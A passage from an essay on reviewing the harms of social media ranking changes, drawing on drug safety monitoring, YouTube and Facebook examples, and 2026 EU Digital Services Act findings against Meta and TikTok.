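Long lists are a problem here too, since almost any assumption about teenagers or politics could plausibly fail. Leveson herself reports that NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and that none of them helped to predict it. A company that checks 50 indicators monthly makes 600 checks a year. If it reacts whenever a figure is 1.96 standard errors from its usual level, chance alone will produce about 30 alarms a year, and the staff will soon stop reading them.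 Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts the false alarms to one or two a year, but each indicator then needs nearly twice as large a sample to detect the same real change.

### The example of medicines

Drug regulators have long accepted that they can't foresee everything. If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials, and it causes liver failure in one in 10,000, there is only about a one in four chance of seeing a single case. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will develop liver failure. Regulators therefore collect reports from doctors and patients for as long as the drug is on sale, and can require new studies, change the warnings or take the drug off the market.

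Such reports work well for rare and striking illnesses but badly for common ones. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its American approval, because a randomized trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people who take painkillers are at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug in any one case. Depression in teenagers is hard to attribute for the same reason. A complaints button would not have revealed that a feed caused it. To find that out, the company would have needed planned comparisons like those in drug trials.

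Vioxx also shows that signs of harm can appear long before anyone acts on them. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among people taking another painkiller, but Merck argued that the other drug protected the heart.

A feed is harder to review than a drug in that engineers keep adjusting its ranking weights, while a drug's chemistry stays the same. But a platform can move half its users to a different ranking overnight, which makes review easier. A drug company can't switch half its patients to a different molecule that quickly.

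### YouTube in 2012 and Facebook in 2018

Here is what the procedure might have looked like for two ranking changes whose assumptions somebody could have written down at the time.

| Change | Assumption | Indicator | What it might have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by expected watch time, 2012 | People are glad of the videos they watch longest | Next-day survey of random viewers, split by age and time of night | Perhaps little for most viewers; unknown for children late at night |
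| The same | Uploaders won't stretch their videos to suit the ranking | Typical length of new videos from large channels, with viewers' ratings | A rise within months, if uploaders adapted as they had to the reward for clicks |
| Facebook favours comments and reshares, 2018 | Posts that draw comments start worthwhile conversations | Share of heavily commented posts that readers call worth their time | Quarrels that rank high and that readers rate low |
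| The same | Publishers and parties go on writing as before | Share of hostile posts in a monthly sample of their output | A rise during 2018, if the later complaints were accurate |

YouTube's change came from a successful review, but the misleading thumbnails that prompted it were visible to anyone, whereas regret over a lost evening doesn't show up on the site. The survey in the first row might not have revealed a problem either, since few of the young Americans polled for Haidt and Rausch wished YouTube didn't exist.

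The fourth row is the most promising for Facebook, and it would have taken little work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of hostile posts from 50 to 60 per cent, the company would have needed about 390 posts from before the change and 390 from after it. A few people could have read that many in a day. One Polish party reported that the negative share of its own posts rose from 50 to 80 per cent, and detecting a rise that large would have taken fewer than 40 posts each time. Mood is much harder to monitor because detecting small effects takes thousands of people in each group, though Facebook had used far more than that in its 2012 experiment.

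The indicator wouldn't have explained the rise, because parties also become more hostile before elections. Facebook would have had to compare the parties' posts with their posts on Twitter, where Facebook's weights didn't decide who saw them. Even so, if Facebook had begun sampling in January 2018, it could have had grounds to reopen its analysis by that summer. Its researchers didn't record the parties' complaints until 2019.

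News is different because Facebook had already announced that publishers' traffic might fall. An indicator for that traffic would certainly have given the company some information, but a warning sign doesn't lead managers to reconsider a loss they have already decided to accept.

### What the law now requires

Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required a version of this from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34 they must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services, both every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Outside auditors check the work annually, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide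 turnover.

The Act's list of risks includes harm to minors and mental well-being, to civic debate and elections, and to the freedom and pluralism of the media. All three rows of the 2009 engineer's table would fit in it, so the law has in effect drawn the wide boundary that a company would not have drawn for itself.

The UK's Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, also requires risk assessments, and a new one before any significant change to a service's design. These assessments cover illegal content and content that harms children, so they do not have to mention newspapers.

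Companies and auditors in Europe have now repeated this process several times. Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the latest reports for the website Tech Policy Press in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Most companies now measure their protection of children against guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, and Meta described those guidelines as "fully integrated". Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that hire them. For example, FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

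The audits have important gaps on ranking and children because many auditors declined to judge any area that a regulator was investigating. They reasoned that the regulator had better information. KPMG, which audits TikTok, therefore gave no opinion on how well it protects minors. Deloitte left out seven risks at the shopping site Shein, some of which concerned how it explains its recommender system and lets users change it. This position is defensible for an auditor, but it leaves the areas under most suspicion without an independent check, and the public has to wait for the regulator.

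In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the Commission faults Meta for leaving personalized recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll out of its risk assessment. It also says Meta disregarded available information about how much time minors spend on the two apps at night. These findings are close to the loss scenario the engineer of 2009 wrote down, but they came 17 years later, when data were available. The findings are preliminary, and Meta disputes the allegations.

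### The Commission's cases in late 2026

TikTok has received three such findings. The first, on February 6, 2026, concerned addictive design. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission says TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll and its recommender system could harm users. TikTok called this "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. A finding on the protection of minors came in July.

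The third, on November 6, covers ranking in the most detail. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission thinks TikTok could give more weight to what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, and test its algorithm regularly, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports TikTok's reply that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate".

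Dropping viewing time would change how TikTok ranks videos, and the American settlement with Meta mostly avoided changes of that kind. Like YouTube's and Facebook's changes, this one would rest on its own assumptions. If TikTok stops counting viewing time, likes, comments and shares will matter more, and video makers will adapt to those. The Commission would be wise to name an indicator to track that adaptation before it insists on the change. Regular testing is the safest item on the Commission's list, because it would help whichever signals TikTok uses.

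None of the addictive-design cases has ended. On December 1, 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reported that the case against Meta was continuing, although the company had settled a separate complaint about its reporting forms. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* adds that an investigation into the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms is also open.

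X waited about 17 months between preliminary findings and a final decision, as Julian Morgan notes in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). At that pace, the first TikTok case would end in the summer of 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation, and appeals could add years. Engineers change ranking weights much faster than that, so a regulator will often judge a version of the system that is no longer in use.

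### Did the companies lack warnings, or reasons to act?

All this assumes that a company would respond if an indicator moved, and much of the record suggests otherwise. An employee warned Facebook in 2017 about the weight it gave emoji reactions, and Instagram's researchers reported on teenage girls' body image in 2019. One could conclude that neither the length of a forecast nor the frequency of reviews mattered much, because the people who received the warnings were paid to increase engagement.

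The history of TikTok's rabbit holes supports this view. In the summer of 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* found that the app could learn a new user's interests in under two hours and then show that user ever narrower material. A few months later, according to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026), TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing runs of similar videos on topics such as extreme dieting or sadness. In 2023, Amnesty International set up accounts posing as 13-year-olds and found that the feed could still draw children into videos about depression and suicide. Almost 18 months later, Amnesty International's *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025) said that the company had not dealt with the risk. The Commission's finding came five years after the newspaper's. TikTok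 says that it has a strong record on safety, and it added a "not interested" button and measures to vary the feed, but the Commission judged these too weak to stop the repetition.

Nobody in that story needed a longer forecast. Leveson's main example supports the same point about monitoring. Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, an audit had listed most of the faulty equipment and practices that led to it, but the company never made sure anyone fixed them. When the plant turned off the refrigeration for its tanks, most likely to save money, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. Leveson concludes that detecting a problem isn't enough unless a management process obliges someone to act.

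The objection holds better for some of the disputed effects than for others. It holds for news, because Facebook expected the loss and went ahead anyway. For teenagers' mental health, it holds for the years after 2019, but before then Instagram seems to have had no measurements to ignore. In 2016, even an independent safety team at Instagram, with no interest in engagement, would have had to ask users about their moods to learn anything about them.

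Greed doesn't fully explain Facebook's delay in acting on hostile posts. The company lost no activity when it finally removed the angry reaction's weight, so its managers had apparently been protecting a weight they didn't need. They could have found that out in 2018 by testing a lower weight on a sample of users. A review that includes testing the alternative can therefore change what a company thinks its interests are.

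Deciding on a threshold in advance helps too. A rule such as "If hostile posts rise by ten points, the old weights come back unless a named executive signs a reason" is much harder to ignore than a memo raising concerns, because doing nothing requires a signature. But this also gives a company a reason not to set thresholds. A jury verdict and a settlement of up to $17 billion were both built partly on internal research, so a lawyer would advise Meta to measure less. This is the best argument for making review a legal duty, because a company that must monitor its users' sleep and show the figures to somebody else can't protect itself by choosing not to measure.

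The duty has to allow experiments. Tubefilter reports that in August 2026 American senators questioned TikTok about an experiment that had denied users protection from dangerous rabbit holes. Their anger is understandable, especially if children were among those users, but a company can't learn whether a safeguard works unless some people go without it for a while. If every such test leads to a hearing, companies will introduce safeguards without testing them. Medical trials require consent, outside approval and rules for stopping early, and a platform could be held to the same conditions.

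### Speech and paperwork

The US government has criticized the EU's measures against technology companies as censorship, and the measures have led to threats of tariffs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. The censorship objection is serious because a finding about videos on sadness and isolation is partly a finding about lawful speech. A company that faces a fine of 6 per cent of its turnover will be tempted to demote everything on those subjects, including a video that persuades a lonely 15-year-old to ring a helpline.

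The danger to free speech depends on the remedy. Ordering TikTok to show less about depression would regulate a topic, while ordering it to obey users who ask to see less of something would leave the choice of topic to them. The second order would still interfere with how a company arranges what it publishes, and an American court might well strike it down, but it is hard to see what idea it would suppress.

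Morgan points out that the DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay, and he expects companies to argue that they couldn't have worked out from Articles 34 and 35 that they had to switch autoplay off. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, acknowledges that addictive design still has no precise definition. Morgan thinks the harm is real and action is overdue, but he objects that the Commission is making up the rules in individual cases when it could publish guidelines on particular risks after public consultation. Guidelines could also name the indicators that every large platform has to report, which would help repeated review more than another finding against TikTok would.

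The reports are currently poorly suited to repeated review. Scott and Jahangir warn that the reports don't establish whether companies keep users safe, only how the companies measure up against the risks the Act lists. Most reports got longer in 2026, but Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one, cutting the number of pages by 45 per cent. Meta also changed how it ranks the risks, and TikTok, Bing and others changed their methods. Each revision may be justified, but readers often can't tell whether a risk has grown since last year. The easiest fix would be to make companies report a few figures the same way every year, such as the share of minors' viewing that happens after midnight, and publish the old measure alongside the new one whenever they change it.
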